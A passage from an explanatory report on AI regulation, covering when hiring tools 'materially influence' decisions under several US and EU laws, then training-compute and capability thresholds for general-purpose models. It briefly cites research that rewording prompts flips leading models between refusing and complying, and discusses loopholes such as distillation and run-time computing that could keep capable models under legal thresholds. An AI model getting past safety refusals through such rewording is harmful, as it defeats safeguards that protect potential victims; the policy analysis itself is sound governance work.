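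People also sometimes give a machine's output too little weight. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) found in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* that radiologists underweighted an AI's predictions relative to their own judgment, and so missed much of the benefit. A person's involvement in a decision is therefore weak evidence of how much the output shaped it. Whether the reviewer also analysed other information, as California requires, is a better indication than the reviewer's job title, but an employer can put that requirement in a written procedure without giving reviewers time to follow it.

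### New York's heaviest factor

New York City's Local Law 144 covers tools that "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making" in hiring and promotion. The city's rules narrow this to cases where the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached in some other way. The employer must then have the tool independently audited each year for race and sex bias, publish a summary of the results, and notify candidates.

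Under this test, whether the law applies can depend on how the employer groups its criteria. Suppose the AI score makes up 30 percent of an applicant's total, the interview 25 percent, a work sample 25 percent and references 20 percent. The AI score is the heaviest criterion, so the law applies. If the employer merges the interview and the work sample into one "human assessment" worth 50 percent, the law no longer applies, even though every applicant's total stays the same.

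The best-known study of the law is *Null Compliance* (2024), by Wright, Muenster and colleagues. They had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for the required documents, much as a job applicant would. They found audit reports from 18 employers (4.6 percent) and notices to candidates from 13 (3.3 percent).

An employer with nothing on its website might not use such a tool, might give another criterion at least as much weight, or might be breaking the law. Only the employer knows how much weight its recruiters give the score, so we can't conclude that 95 percent of the employers broke the law. Bommasani and colleagues warn about this "null compliance," a term from Wright and colleagues.

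The audits that employers publish may also be the more favorable ones. Auditors report an *impact ratio*, the rate at which a tool selects members of one group divided by the rate for the group it selects most often. US employment practice commonly treats a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, and nearly all the ratios Wright and colleagues found were above 0.8. The tools may be fair, but an employer that gets a bad result also has good reason to reconsider whether the law applies to it, and may then not publish the audit.

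The New York State Comptroller's office later audited the city's enforcement of the law in *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025). The city's consumer protection department relied mainly on complaints and received only two in the law's first two years. When auditors made test calls to the city's helpline to complain about hiring tools, staff misrouted 75 percent of the calls. The department had also reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the state's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

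The word "potential" matters because the auditors also could not tell from a website how much weight an employer gave its tool. Still, the gap between one and 17 suggests that weak enforcement explains part of the silence. Applicants are unlikely to complain about a tool they don't know about, and the notice that would have told them about it is among the missing documents.

### Colorado's two definitions

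Colorado's 2024 law, SB 24-205, covered AI systems that made a consequential decision or were a "substantial factor" in one. It defined that term more loosely than the wording suggests, since the output only had to assist in the decision and be capable of altering the outcome. Any AI-generated content about a person counted if someone used it as a basis for the decision. The law would have required employers to take reasonable care against discrimination, run a risk management programme and assess each system's impact. After a delay, the legislature replaced it before it took effect.

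The replacement is the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026). It covers "automated decision-making technology" (ADMT) that materially influences decisions about jobs, housing, education, lending, insurance, health care or essential public services. An output materially influences a decision if it meets two conditions:

1. It is a "non-de minimis factor" in the decision, meaning more than a negligible one.
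2. It affects the outcome. Constraining, ranking, scoring, recommending and classifying are listed as ways of doing so, along with anything else that meaningfully alters how someone makes the decision.

The second condition is the main change from 2024, since an output that could have altered the outcome but did not is no longer enough. The condition's last phrase partly undoes this change, because a ranking that only changes the order in which a recruiter reads the files has arguably altered how she decides, even if she chooses the same ten people.

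Incidental, trivial and clerical uses do not count as material influence. The Colorado General Assembly also excluded a list of ordinary technologies, such as calculators, spam filters, spell-checkers and spreadsheets that need human analysis and contain no machine learning. The exclusions also cover tools used solely to summarise, organise, translate, draft or route information for human review, and narrow procedural tasks that produce no prediction or inference about a person.

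#### The chatbot exclusion

Another exclusion covers technology that communicates with consumers in ordinary language to inform them, answer questions, make recommendations or generate content. It applies only if an acceptable use policy prohibits using the generated content in a consequential decision, and nobody has contracted, advertised, marketed, configured or intended the technology for such a decision.

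The general office assistant whose terms forbid recruitment could qualify for Colorado's exclusion, as long as it is not marketed for recruitment either. As under the European Commission's draft guidelines, a disclaimer alone is not enough, because an advertisement about shortlisting would break Colorado's second condition. The two approaches differ on an assistant sold "for every task in your business". Colorado's exclusion has no equivalent of the Commission's foreseeability test, so the provider could reasonably argue that it never marketed the assistant for hiring.

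An employer that uses the assistant to rank applicants anyway is in a weaker position. The exclusion requires that the technology not be configured or intended "by a person" for consequential decisions, and an employer is a person too. On that reading, the provider's use policy does not protect an employer that sets the assistant up for hiring.

#### Who has to prove influence

The statute allows Colorado's attorney general to clarify "materially influence" by rule. The Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026), published in August, set out two standards for deciding whether a factor was de minimis. Under Standard 1, a factor was de minimis only if its impact was trifling, trivial or incidental, and the presence of weightier factors did not make it de minimis. Under Standard 2, a factor was de minimis if it was not a "substantial factor", and it could fall short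 of that if independent information played a significantly larger role.

If an employer gives the AI score 20 percent of the weight and human assessments 80 percent, Standard 1 would cover the tool, but Standard 2 might well not. The law firm Fisher Phillips, in *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions*, told employers that the choice between them would determine whether some of the most common recruiting tools fell under the law. Equal weight seems to be enough for coverage in Colorado. The Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), a draft from the same month, included a sample disclosure by an employer that weighted an AI score equally with its interviewers' scores. That employer would be exempt in New York because the AI score does not outweigh the others.

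The Colorado Department of Law proposed the same presumption for both standards. It would presume material influence if an output, such as a score or ranking, was about the individual, the decision-maker saw it or used it to screen information, and the result was consistent with it. The employer could then rebut the presumption with evidence.

Business groups objected. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, in its *Comment on Colorado ADMT*, complained that the state's definitions were broader than those in California's rules and the GDPR. By October the department had chosen Standard 2, which the Chamber supported. But Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, argued on the Chamber's behalf that the presumption still confused correlation with causation, because it would apply even when a trained reviewer independently reached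 the same conclusion as the tool.

The objection is correct but incomplete. Suppose recruiters who have not seen the tool's recommendations agree with them for 80 applicants out of 100, and recruiters who have seen them agree for 92. If seeing a recommendation never pushes anyone away from it, the tool changed 12 decisions, but a presumption based on agreement covers all 92. But the state cannot tell which 12 they were, while the employer could at least estimate the number by having recruiters record their own view of some applicants before seeing the recommendations. Standard 1 listed such records as evidence for the employer.

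Putting the burden on the employer also avoids the problem in New York, where a company can privately decide that its tool doesn't matter much and publish nothing. A wrong presumption does less harm than it would have under the 2024 law, because the new duties are mostly to notify, explain, keep records and reconsider.

The rules that the attorney general adopted on 19 November keep a presumption of material influence. *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026) quotes one of their examples, in which a hiring manager reviews work samples, interviews every candidate and also looks at each candidate's AI score. Because she saw the score while deciding, the rules presume that it materially influenced her decision. She can probably rebut this with evidence of her own review, but she cannot if she simply hires the top name on a ranked list.

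Useful evidence includes an independent analysis of substantial other information, the authority and expertise to carry it out, and the time reasonably necessary to do so. A decision that went against the AI's output is also useful evidence. Dell'Acqua's findings on recruiters support the time condition, which an employer would struggle to meet if its recruiter handled 400 applicants in an hour.

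If the tool is covered, a rejected applicant must get an explanation within 30 days and can request a review by a human, who may not use AI. According to Staney, the rules are not yet final, and a court order in a lawsuit by the AI company xAI has paused enforcement until two weeks after the judge rules.

### The EU's exemption for low influence

Under the EU AI Act, a system's influence on decisions matters only after its purpose has put it on the high-risk list. Article 6(3) exempts a listed system that does not pose a significant risk of harm, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". The European Commission's draft guidelines treat four conditions as the complete test for this exemption. Under the draft guidelines, a system that meets any one of them is exempt, and there is no separate assessment of how risky it is.

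- **A narrow procedural task.** The system changes the format of data or puts it into fixed categories. The Commission's example sorts school applications by the grade applied for. A system that scores, ranks or labels material as more or less useful does not qualify, because it makes a value judgment.
- **Improving finished human work.** A person has completed something and the system refines it, for instance by pointing out contradictions in a written decision. It must not produce a materially different result.
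- **Detecting patterns in past decisions.** The system compares completed assessments with earlier ones and points out departures. It must not replace or influence an assessment without proper human review.
- **A preparatory task.** The system supplies general input before the assessment begins, such as references to the relevant legal provisions. A specific recommendation about a case is too close to the decision.

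A system cannot use any of the four conditions if it performs *profiling*, which means automated processing of personal data to evaluate someone's personal aspects, such as performance at work, reliability or behaviour. This removes most of the exemption's value in recruitment, since software that provides useful information about an applicant usually evaluates her. The rule also covers profiling of people other than applicants. The European Commission describes a system that looks for departures from a company's usual recruitment decisions and, in doing so, evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics. It could meet the condition on past decisions, but it stays high-risk because it profiles the recruiters.

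Under the EU AI Act, adding a human reviewer does not by itself change a system's risk class. The European Commission reasons that a person's involvement cannot alter a system's purpose, so a tool for ranking job applicants is still one when a recruiter reviews its output. The Act already requires human oversight of every high-risk system, and it would be odd if meeting that requirement exempted the provider from the others. Human involvement can only help show that the system's own task is minor. If a recruiter reads every CV carefully, the ranking tool could fall outside California's rules, but in the EU her review is part of complying with the Act.

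A provider cannot avoid coverage by splitting a tool into modules. If one module extracts qualifications, another compares them with the job description and a third displays the result, the European Commission assesses all three as one system whenever their combined output materially influences decisions.

Providers judge for themselves whether they qualify, as employers do in New York, but before selling the system they must record which condition applies and why the system does no profiling, and register the system in the EU database. Authorities can request the assessment, reclassify the system and impose penalties. Employers can look up a tool in the database before buying it. A provider that decides its product was never on the high-risk list has nothing to register, so the database does not help in those cases.

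### Four versions of the hiring tool

Suppose the software company sells its tool in four versions. The first ranks the applicants. The second checks decisions the recruiter has already made and flags any that seem inconsistent with earlier ones. The third summarizes each CV in half a page, without scoring it. The fourth sorts applications into folders by job.

| Test | Ranks applicants | Flags odd decisions afterwards | Summarises CVs | Sorts by job |
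| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California | Covered for applicants whose files nobody reads | Outside | Outside if the recruiter also consults the CVs | Outside |
| GDPR Article 22 | Covered if rejections draw strongly on the ranking | Outside if people really decide | Probably outside | Outside |
| New York City | Covered if rank is the heaviest criterion | Covered if the flag overrules the recruiter | Probably outside | Outside |
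| Colorado SB 26-189 | Presumed covered | Covered if the flag changes the result | Outside unless it characterises applicants | Outside |
| Colorado SB 24-205 | Covered | Outside, given sufficient human review | Probably covered | Outside |
| EU AI Act | High-risk | Exempt only if it profiles nobody | Doubtful | Exempt |

The sorting version meets none of the tests, because it does not assess whether anyone should get a job. The ranking version meets all of them, although California, the GDPR and New York each leave the employer some room to argue otherwise.

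If the recruiter has already rejected someone when the software flags the decision, and she stands by it, the flag had no effect on the outcome. If she had decided to hire someone but withdraws the offer after seeing a flag that the choice is unusual, the flag probably did materially influence her decision under Colorado's new law. The state's 2024 law exempted pattern detection, but the new one does not. In the EU, a provider would struggle to flag individual applicants without profiling them, because the software has to evaluate a rejected candidate to point out that she resembles people the company usually hires. A version that reports only that one department's rejection rate has doubled since spring is much safer.

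The summarising version is the hardest to classify, and perhaps the most important, since any general assistant can summarise a CV. A summary that lists an applicant's last three jobs and their dates is close to reformatting. One that adds "limited leadership experience" draws a conclusion about her, and a recruiter with 399 other summaries to read may never check it against the CV. Colorado's August draft counted any "opinion, characterization, or non-objective conclusion" as an inference, so the comment about leadership could bring the tool under the law. The EU's draft guidelines lead to a similar result, because they don't treat evaluating an individual case as preparatory work.

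Even a summary without adjectives must omit something. If the software leaves a year of voluntary work out of one applicant's half-page summary but includes it in another's, it has influenced the decision without producing a score, label or opinion, and the recruiter sees nothing that would reveal this.

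## Thresholds based on training compute

The tests described so far all depend on how a system is used. The general-purpose model underneath the hiring tool has no single use, and its provider may never learn that a recruiter is ranking people with it. The same model might also help someone break into a hospital's computers, a use no provider would advertise. Legislators who worry about that kind of harm want to identify the models before anyone builds on them. They have mostly settled on *training compute* as the test, meaning the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model.

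### Six operations per parameter per token

A language model contains billions of adjustable numbers called *parameters*. Training shows it a great deal of text, cut into *tokens* (words or pieces of words), and adjusts the parameters so that the model gets better at predicting the next token. Each prediction takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out the adjustments takes about four more. For a language model that uses all its parameters on every token, this gives a simple estimate:

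training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training compute is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Training one with 405 billion parameters on 15.6 trillion tokens takes 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13), or about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the growth of AI, gives the same figure for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. The EU's main threshold is 10^25 FLOP, so the first model is below it and the second used almost four times that amount.

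A model's training compute depends on the amount of training data as well as the number of parameters. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) lists one reference model with 3.8 billion parameters at 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. Another has only 600 million parameters but comes to 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP because its developer trained it on eleven times as much text.

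A developer can also calculate training compute from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they ran, their top speed and the share of that speed they reached. An Nvidia H100 chip has a top speed of 989 trillion operations a second. If 10,000 of them run at half that speed, they reach 10^25 FLOP in about 23 days.

### Three lines

| Line | Source | Effect of crossing it | Status |
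| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10^23 | European Commission's guidelines | Suggests that the model is general-purpose | In use since August 2025 |
| 10^25 | EU AI Act, Article 51 | Creates a presumption of systemic risk | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 |
| 10^26 | US Executive Order 14110 | Required reports to the government | Revoked in January 2025 |
| 10^26 | California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | Makes the model a "frontier" model | California's law in force since January 2026 |

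The AI Act defines a general-purpose model by its generality, without a numerical threshold. The European Commission decided that it was not feasible to list the tasks such a model must perform, so it set an indicative compute threshold. A model probably counts as general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 FLOP to train and can generate language, or images or video from text. However, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP is not general-purpose if it can only transcribe speech, and an unusually versatile model qualifies even if it took less compute than the threshold. Providers of general-purpose models must document them, inform the companies that build on them, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content.

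Above 10^25 floating-point operations, the Act presumes that a model has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and therefore poses systemic risk. The provider must then also evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. It must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. Since companies budget their computing long in advance, the Commission expects them to estimate the total before the main training run begins.

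To rebut the presumption, a provider has to show that its model is not among the most advanced. The duties continue while the European Commission considers the request. Good safeguards do not help the provider's case, because the Commission reasons that a model with safeguards still poses the risk, which the provider has to keep managing. The Commission can also impose the duties on a model below the compute threshold by designating it.

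In the United States the usual figure is ten times higher. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required developers to tell the government about training runs above 10^26 operations, how they protected the resulting model, and what their safety tests had found. According to Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill that used the same number, in 2024 and questioned whether a law should look at computation and cost at all instead of a system's actual risks. A year later he signed SB 53, which also sets its threshold at 10^26 operations and adds a revenue test for its heavier duties.

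### What goes into the total

The formula covers one training run, but developers now do a lot of other computing around that run. A law that sets a compute threshold has to specify which of this computing counts, and the laws differ. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law review article, notes that most published estimates count only the final run of *pre-training*, the long first stage of training on general text. They leave out *fine-tuning*, which is further training on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of examples.

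The EU includes it. For the 10^25 line, the European Commission wants providers to count, as a general rule, all computing that contributes to the model's capabilities:

- **Counted:** pre-training, fine-tuning, the generation of private synthetic data (including data the provider then throws away), and the training of any older models whose parameters went into the new one.
- **Not counted:** the generation of synthetic data that anyone can access, safety tests, failed experiments, the training of *reward models* (which grade another model's answers during its training), and the training of a larger model that the new one learned to imitate.

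For the 10^23 line, a provider counts only the computing that directly changes the model's parameters.

The rule on synthetic data can determine whether a model crosses the threshold. Suppose one trillion of the 15 trillion tokens for the 70-billion-parameter model came from the 405-billion-parameter model. Generating text takes only the prediction step, about two operations per parameter per token, so a trillion tokens take 8.1 × 10^23 FLOP. The total rises from 6.3 × 10^24 to 7.1 × 10^24 FLOP, still below the threshold. But if the provider generated ten trillion tokens and kept the best tenth, generation used 8.1 × 10^24 FLOP and the total is 1.4 × 10^25, which is over. Because public data does not count, the provider could get back under the threshold by publishing all ten trillion tokens, without changing the model's capabilities.

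Generating training data can take far more compute than learning from it. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, gives the example of AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Choosing a move in those games took about 5.4 × 10^13 operations, and learning from the move took about 10^11. A rule that counted only the learning would have missed more than 99 percent of the compute. Language models increasingly learn in a similar way, by attempting problems and having their answers graded, so whether a rule counts generation matters more each year.

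The Commission has not revised these rules in 2026. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements on 2 August* (2026) lists the July amendments, none of which changes a compute threshold, and still refers providers to the 2025 guidelines. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, has also published answers to common questions. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that these answers explain how systemic-risk status relates to the thresholds.

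### The argument for a first filter

Heim and Koessler (2024) argue in *Training Compute Thresholds* (a different paper from the later EU study with the same main title, which Heim also co-wrote) that the amount of compute used to train a model is related to the risk it poses. More training compute lowers a model's *loss*, its error in predicting text, regularly enough that researchers speak of *scaling laws*. Models with lower loss tend to be more capable. More capable models pose greater risks, because some abilities help attackers and because people rely more heavily on a better model, so its failures can do more harm.

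They also give practical reasons for using training compute as a threshold. A developer can calculate it early and at little cost, and a cloud company that rents out the chips can check it without knowing how the model works. Compute is expensive, so a high threshold leaves out universities and small firms. Developers also gain little by using less compute to stay under the threshold, because with the same methods, this produces a weaker, less dangerous model.

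Heim and Koessler conclude that compute should serve as a first filter. It should determine which models developers must report to a regulator and examine closely, while the results of those examinations determine what safeguards a model needs. They call compute a crude proxy for capabilities and "an even cruder proxy" for large-scale harm.

Erben and colleagues report that training compute only weakly predicts a model's average performance across many tasks, and doesn't reliably predict its performance on a single task. Regulators usually care about single tasks, such as finding security flaws. Abilities can also appear abruptly as compute increases. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* reports that early versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 could hardly add or subtract until training compute reached about 2 × 10^22 FLOP.

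The computer scientist Sara Hooker criticises the chain as a whole in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). As Ansari (2026) summarises her view in *Beyond Training*, the relationship between training compute and risk is not stable, and more compute does not always mean more risk. She also points out that many techniques improve a model dramatically without adding to its training compute, so thresholds do not account for them. Heim and Koessler reply that she raises real difficulties but pays too little attention to what the thresholds are for.

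Epoch AI makes the objection more specific in three ways, in an essay written with people from Google DeepMind's policy newsletter (Google is one of the companies the thresholds cover). First, some training operations improve a model more than others. OpenAI's o1 was probably GPT-4o plus some training in step-by-step reasoning, which likely used less than a tenth of the compute of the original pre-training. With that training and more time to work on each question, its score on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, rose from 48 to 77 percent. Epoch AI thinks the score would have barely moved if OpenAI had used the same compute for more pre-training. Second, the usual count of training compute leaves out work that matters, such as training reward models. Third, a finished model can do more when a company connects it to a web browser or a programming environment, which takes no training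 compute.

This evidence weakens one of Heim and Koessler's reasons for counting only pre-training compute, which was that fine-tuning usually added only about 1 percent to the total, and at most about 14 percent in the large models they knew of. Erben and colleagues note that the Chinese company DeepSeek then used roughly 20 percent of the compute for its R1 model on training after pre-training. The EU's broader count now looks like the better choice, although it still treats an operation used for reasoning as equal to any other.

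The claim that developers gain nothing by evading a compute threshold holds only if training methods stay the same, and methods improve. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* cites research finding that better algorithms are equivalent to a doubling of compute about every nine months. At that pace, a model that needed 10^25 FLOP in mid-2024 would need a tenth of that 30 months later, even if no one were trying to evade the threshold. Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* contrasts compute thresholds with the asset thresholds in banking law. Banks generally want to grow, but compute is a cost that AI developers would try to reduce even if no law existed.

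Most of these objections show that compute measures danger poorly, and Heim and Koessler agree. But compute can still be a useful filter if it catches the dangerous models, even if the providers of some harmless ones have to do unnecessary testing. Transformer argues that testing every model for dangerous abilities instead would ruin small developers and waste most of the effort. Other measures, such as the number of users, are available too late. Epoch AI itself expects the most advanced abilities to keep appearing first in the models with the most compute.

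The damaging cases are dangerous models trained with less compute than the threshold. These are easiest to imagine after the most advanced models have improved, when a second developer can reproduce the previous year's most alarming ability with a fraction of the compute.

### Getting more from less compute

*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) examines four techniques that could leave a capable model below a compute threshold and proposes a legal fix for each. It was written while Executive Order 14110 was still in force and before the EU guidelines came out, and regulators have since closed some of the gaps.

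The order did not make clear whether fine-tuning counted toward the threshold. A developer could train a model with 9 × 10^25 operations, fine-tune it with another 2 × 10^25, and argue that it had never crossed 10^26. Pistillo and Villalobos found that fine-tuning produces a statistically significant gain in general performance (about 2 percent) once it reaches 14.4 percent of the original training compute, so they would count it whenever it exceeds 15 percent. In the example, fine-tuning comes to 22 percent, so it would count and the model would exceed the threshold. The EU and California's SB 53 take the simpler approach of counting all fine-tuning compute.

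*Model expansion* means growing a small trained model into a larger one instead of training the larger one from scratch. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that this saves 20 to 76 percent of the training compute, and they want regulators to add the saved compute to the model's total. If a developer reaches its final model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP, training the same model from scratch would have taken between 1.1 × 10^25 (9 ÷ 0.8) and 3.8 × 10^25 (9 ÷ 0.24). Even the lower figure is above the EU's threshold. The EU's guidelines count the compute used to train the small model whose parameters went into the large one, but they ignore the saving. The estimated range is also so wide that a provider and a regulator could choose different figures from it and both defend their choice.

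#### A student below its teacher's line

The third technique is reuse, in which a new model learns from an older one. The best-known form is *distillation*. A smaller "student" model learns to reproduce the output of a larger "teacher", often including the probability the teacher gave to every possible next token. That tells the student far more than the one token that happened to come next. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, an early example, which kept 97 percent of its teacher's performance for 3 percent of the compute. (The two other forms that Pistillo and Villalobos discuss, kickstarting and reincarnation, apply the same idea to systems that learn by trial and error.)

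Suppose the provider of the 405-billion-parameter model uses it to teach a student with 70 billion parameters, on 6 trillion tokens of text.

| Computing | Calculation | FLOP | Counted in the EU? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training the student | 6 × 70 billion × 6 trillion | 2.5 × 10^24 | Yes |
| Running the teacher on the same text | 2 × 405 billion × 6 trillion | 4.9 × 10^24 | Probably |
| Training the teacher | 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | No |

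The student's official total is 7.4 × 10^24, which is below the threshold, but including the teacher's training would raise it to 4.5 × 10^25, well above. The second row is marked "probably" because the guidelines count the generation of private synthetic data but don't specify whether a teacher's probabilities are data of that kind. Erben and colleagues would count them. The provider can use about 8 trillion tokens before the student crosses the threshold if the probabilities count, and almost 24 trillion if they don't.

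A provider that distills its own model has the stronger argument that the student is a new model, though the guidelines give the Commission some basis for disagreeing. They treat everything a provider develops downstream of a large pre-training run as one model, and they mention distillation among the techniques that make a model's boundaries hard to draw. If the student counted as the same model, it would share its teacher's status whatever its own compute total. But a student with a large training run of its own looks more like a new model, and the Commission's exclusion of the teacher's training from the student's total would make little difference if every student inherited its teacher's status. Another company that distilled the same teacher would have an even stronger argument.

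Pistillo and Villalobos propose that regulators allow for reuse of a model cutting a developer's training compute by up to ten times. The student's own 2.5 × 10^24 would then count as up to 2.5 × 10^25, which is over the threshold. They were mainly worried about teachers that are also below the threshold, in which case no regulator is watching either model. A flat factor of ten doesn't account for the fact that a student learns less from a poor teacher than from an excellent one. It would also catch many small, cheap models distilled for everyday uses like summarising email.

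#### More computing at run time

The fourth technique shifts computation from training to use. A model can reason at length before answering, or produce a thousand answers and keep the best. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the most economical amount of computing per answer can make up for a hundredfold cut in training compute. For mathematics and programming, using 100,000 to a million times that amount could allow a developer to cut training compute by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. They note that these estimates come from experiments designed for other purposes.

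In Ansari's illustration, a model that would otherwise need 10^26 FLOP of training might need only 10^24 if it uses more computing at run time. No threshold regime Ansari reviewed attaches any duty to run-time computing. Pistillo and Villalobos recommend that regulators take it into account. This is harder than their other proposed fixes because a provider does not know before training how much run-time computing its customers will use, and customers can change that amount every day. Counting it would therefore weaken the main attraction of a training-compute threshold, which was that a company could work out in advance whether it was covered.

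Cost limits the problem to some extent. A company with millions of users can't easily afford a thousand times the computing on every question, and would do better to train a larger model. But an attacker looking for a working exploit needs only one good answer. The problem is therefore worst for the rare, severe misuse that the thresholds are meant to catch.

### How many models, and where to draw the line

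The latest public counts date from mid-2025, and the real numbers must now be much higher. The Stack reported in July 2025 that Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above 10^23, and possibly another 126. Epoch AI found 33 models above 10^25 and could not rule out 22 more. It had numerical estimates for 25 of the 33 and put two of them above 10^26: xAI's Grok-3 at 4.6 × 10^26 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 at a "speculative" 1.5 × 10^26. At the end of 2024, Pistillo and Villalobos had counted about 20 models above 10^25 and none above 10^26.

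Even these counts are approximate, because many companies no longer disclose how they train their models. Epoch AI had to estimate some models' training compute from their test scores. When it tried this method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028.

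Erben and colleagues think the EU's threshold already covers too many models, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk. They recommend raising it to 10^26, reviewing it twice a year and aiming to cover the 10 to 20 most advanced models, a number that the authorities could examine properly. Of the models with numerical estimates in mid-2025, though, only two were above 10^26. The researchers also suggest a threshold that adjusts automatically, for instance to a tenth of the compute used in the largest known training run. With Grok-3 as the largest, that would have been 4.6 × 10^25, and six of the models with estimates were above it.

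Whether a compute threshold should rise or fall over time depends on its purpose. A regulator who wants to see abilities when they first appear should raise it as the largest training runs grow. One who wants to cover every model with a certain dangerous ability should lower it, because better methods keep reducing the compute that ability requires. Erben and colleagues add that a lower threshold would cover many more models than a regulator could assess. Society may also adapt, so that an ability that looked alarming at first becomes manageable.

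The wording of the AI Act favours the first aim. It ties systemic risk to the capabilities of "the most advanced models", and the European Commission says that it does not regard this as a fixed level. A fixed compute threshold therefore fits the definition less well as models advance. A company that trains a model with 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP in December 2026 must notify the Commission and take on the full set of duties, though the model is probably far from the frontier. The company has a good chance of rebutting the presumption, since the Commission considers how far a model exceeds the threshold. But changing the threshold, which the Commission can do without a new law, would be better than relying on a growing number of successful rebuttals.

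### Checking the declared figure

The EU depends on providers to report their own totals, using any estimation method they believe is accurate to within 30 percent. A provider that reports 9 × 10^24 in good faith may therefore actually have used 1.17 × 10^25. Erben and colleagues compared hardware-based and formula-based estimates for 23 models and found that they differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. Near the threshold, the choice of method can determine whether a model's reported total exceeds it. A provider with a hardware-based estimate of 1.2 × 10^25 and a formula-based estimate of 8.6 × 10^24 can report the second.

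They propose requiring both figures and using the geometric mean, the square root of their product, which here is 1.02 × 10^25, just over the threshold. A large gap between the two figures would also be a sign that someone has left out some computing, because the hardware total normally includes all of it. The Commission did not adopt this proposal.

Finding an undeclared training run is harder. Erben and colleagues suggest that cloud companies could be required to identify their largest customers, as banks are, and that regulators could keep a list of big computing clusters and their owners. They doubt that the AI Act gives the authorities the power to demand data from cloud companies. Most of these checks would also need international cooperation. Developers can spread training over many sites, which makes a run less conspicuous. But a large training run involves many people. According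 to Transformer, it is hard to imagine a company spending hundreds of millions on a model and then brazenly lying to the government about it, with a good chance that someone finds out.

The AI Office now has some of the means to find out. It has opened a confidential channel for people who work with model providers to report violations, as Erben and colleagues had recommended. Its powers to enforce the rules on general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026, and Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that it sent providers its first formal requests three weeks later. Providers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before August 2025, which include most of those in Epoch AI's count.

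A regulator can also compare a model's test scores with its declared compute and investigate any model that scores much higher than its compute would suggest. This method is off by a factor of 2.2 on average, so it would catch a provider that declared a tenth of its real total but not one that left out a third. It would also flag the 70-billion-parameter student, which scores high because it was trained on its teacher's outputs, even though its provider declared every operation the rules asked for. Someone would have to test what the student can do to find out whether it is dangerous.

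## Thresholds based on what a model can do

A *capability threshold* is a level of demonstrated ability, usually a dangerous one, above which a legal duty applies. It is meant to cover models that a compute threshold misses, such as a small model that learned from a large one and can do more than expected from its own training compute.

Writing such a threshold takes five steps. For the attack on a hospital's computers, they might go like this:

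1. The harm scenario is that someone with no training in computer security breaks into a hospital's network and locks the patient records.
2. The ability needed is to find a flaw in widely used software and write an *exploit*, a program that uses the flaw to get in, without an expert's help.
3. The test is a set of 100 programs with flaws known to the testers. The model gets a fixed time to break into each one.
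4. The pass mark is 50.
5. The duty is to protect the model's files against theft and block hacking requests before release.

The term "pass mark" is slightly misleading because providers would rather their models score below it. A low score saves them money, and they often run the test themselves.

Each step can go wrong separately. Many break-ins start with a stolen password, which this test doesn't measure. The 100 programs may be easier or harder to attack than a hospital's real systems. It would also be difficult to explain to a provider why the threshold is 50 rather than 40.

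### Ability and risk

A *risk threshold* also accounts for how likely the harm is and how well safeguards work. Suppose 200 people a year try to use the model to attack a hospital. The safeguards stop 99 percent of them, and one in five of those who get through succeeds. The expected number of successful attacks is 200 × 0.01 × 0.2, or 0.4 a year. If the regulator tolerates one a year, the provider can release the model.

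Now suppose the provider publishes the model's files, so anyone can run the model and remove its safeguards. All 200 people get through, and the expected number rises to 40. The model's score on the 100 tasks is the same in both cases, so a capability threshold would cover both cases or neither.

The risk threshold fits the law's purpose more closely, but applying it requires several numbers that nobody knows well. The effectiveness of safeguards alone is hard to measure. Levy and Perl cite research in which small changes to a prompt's wording or format switched leading models between refusing and complying 5 to 20 percent of the time. At the 5 percent rate, if each of the 198 people whom the safeguards stopped reworded the request once, about ten more would get through. That would make 12 in all and raise the estimate from 0.4 attacks a year to 2.4, which is over the limit, even though the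 model and its safeguards had not changed.

A capability threshold avoids these guesses, so it works better for deciding which providers must examine their models closely. Whether a provider should then release a particular model depends on its risk. EU law roughly follows this division.

### The EU's test for advanced models

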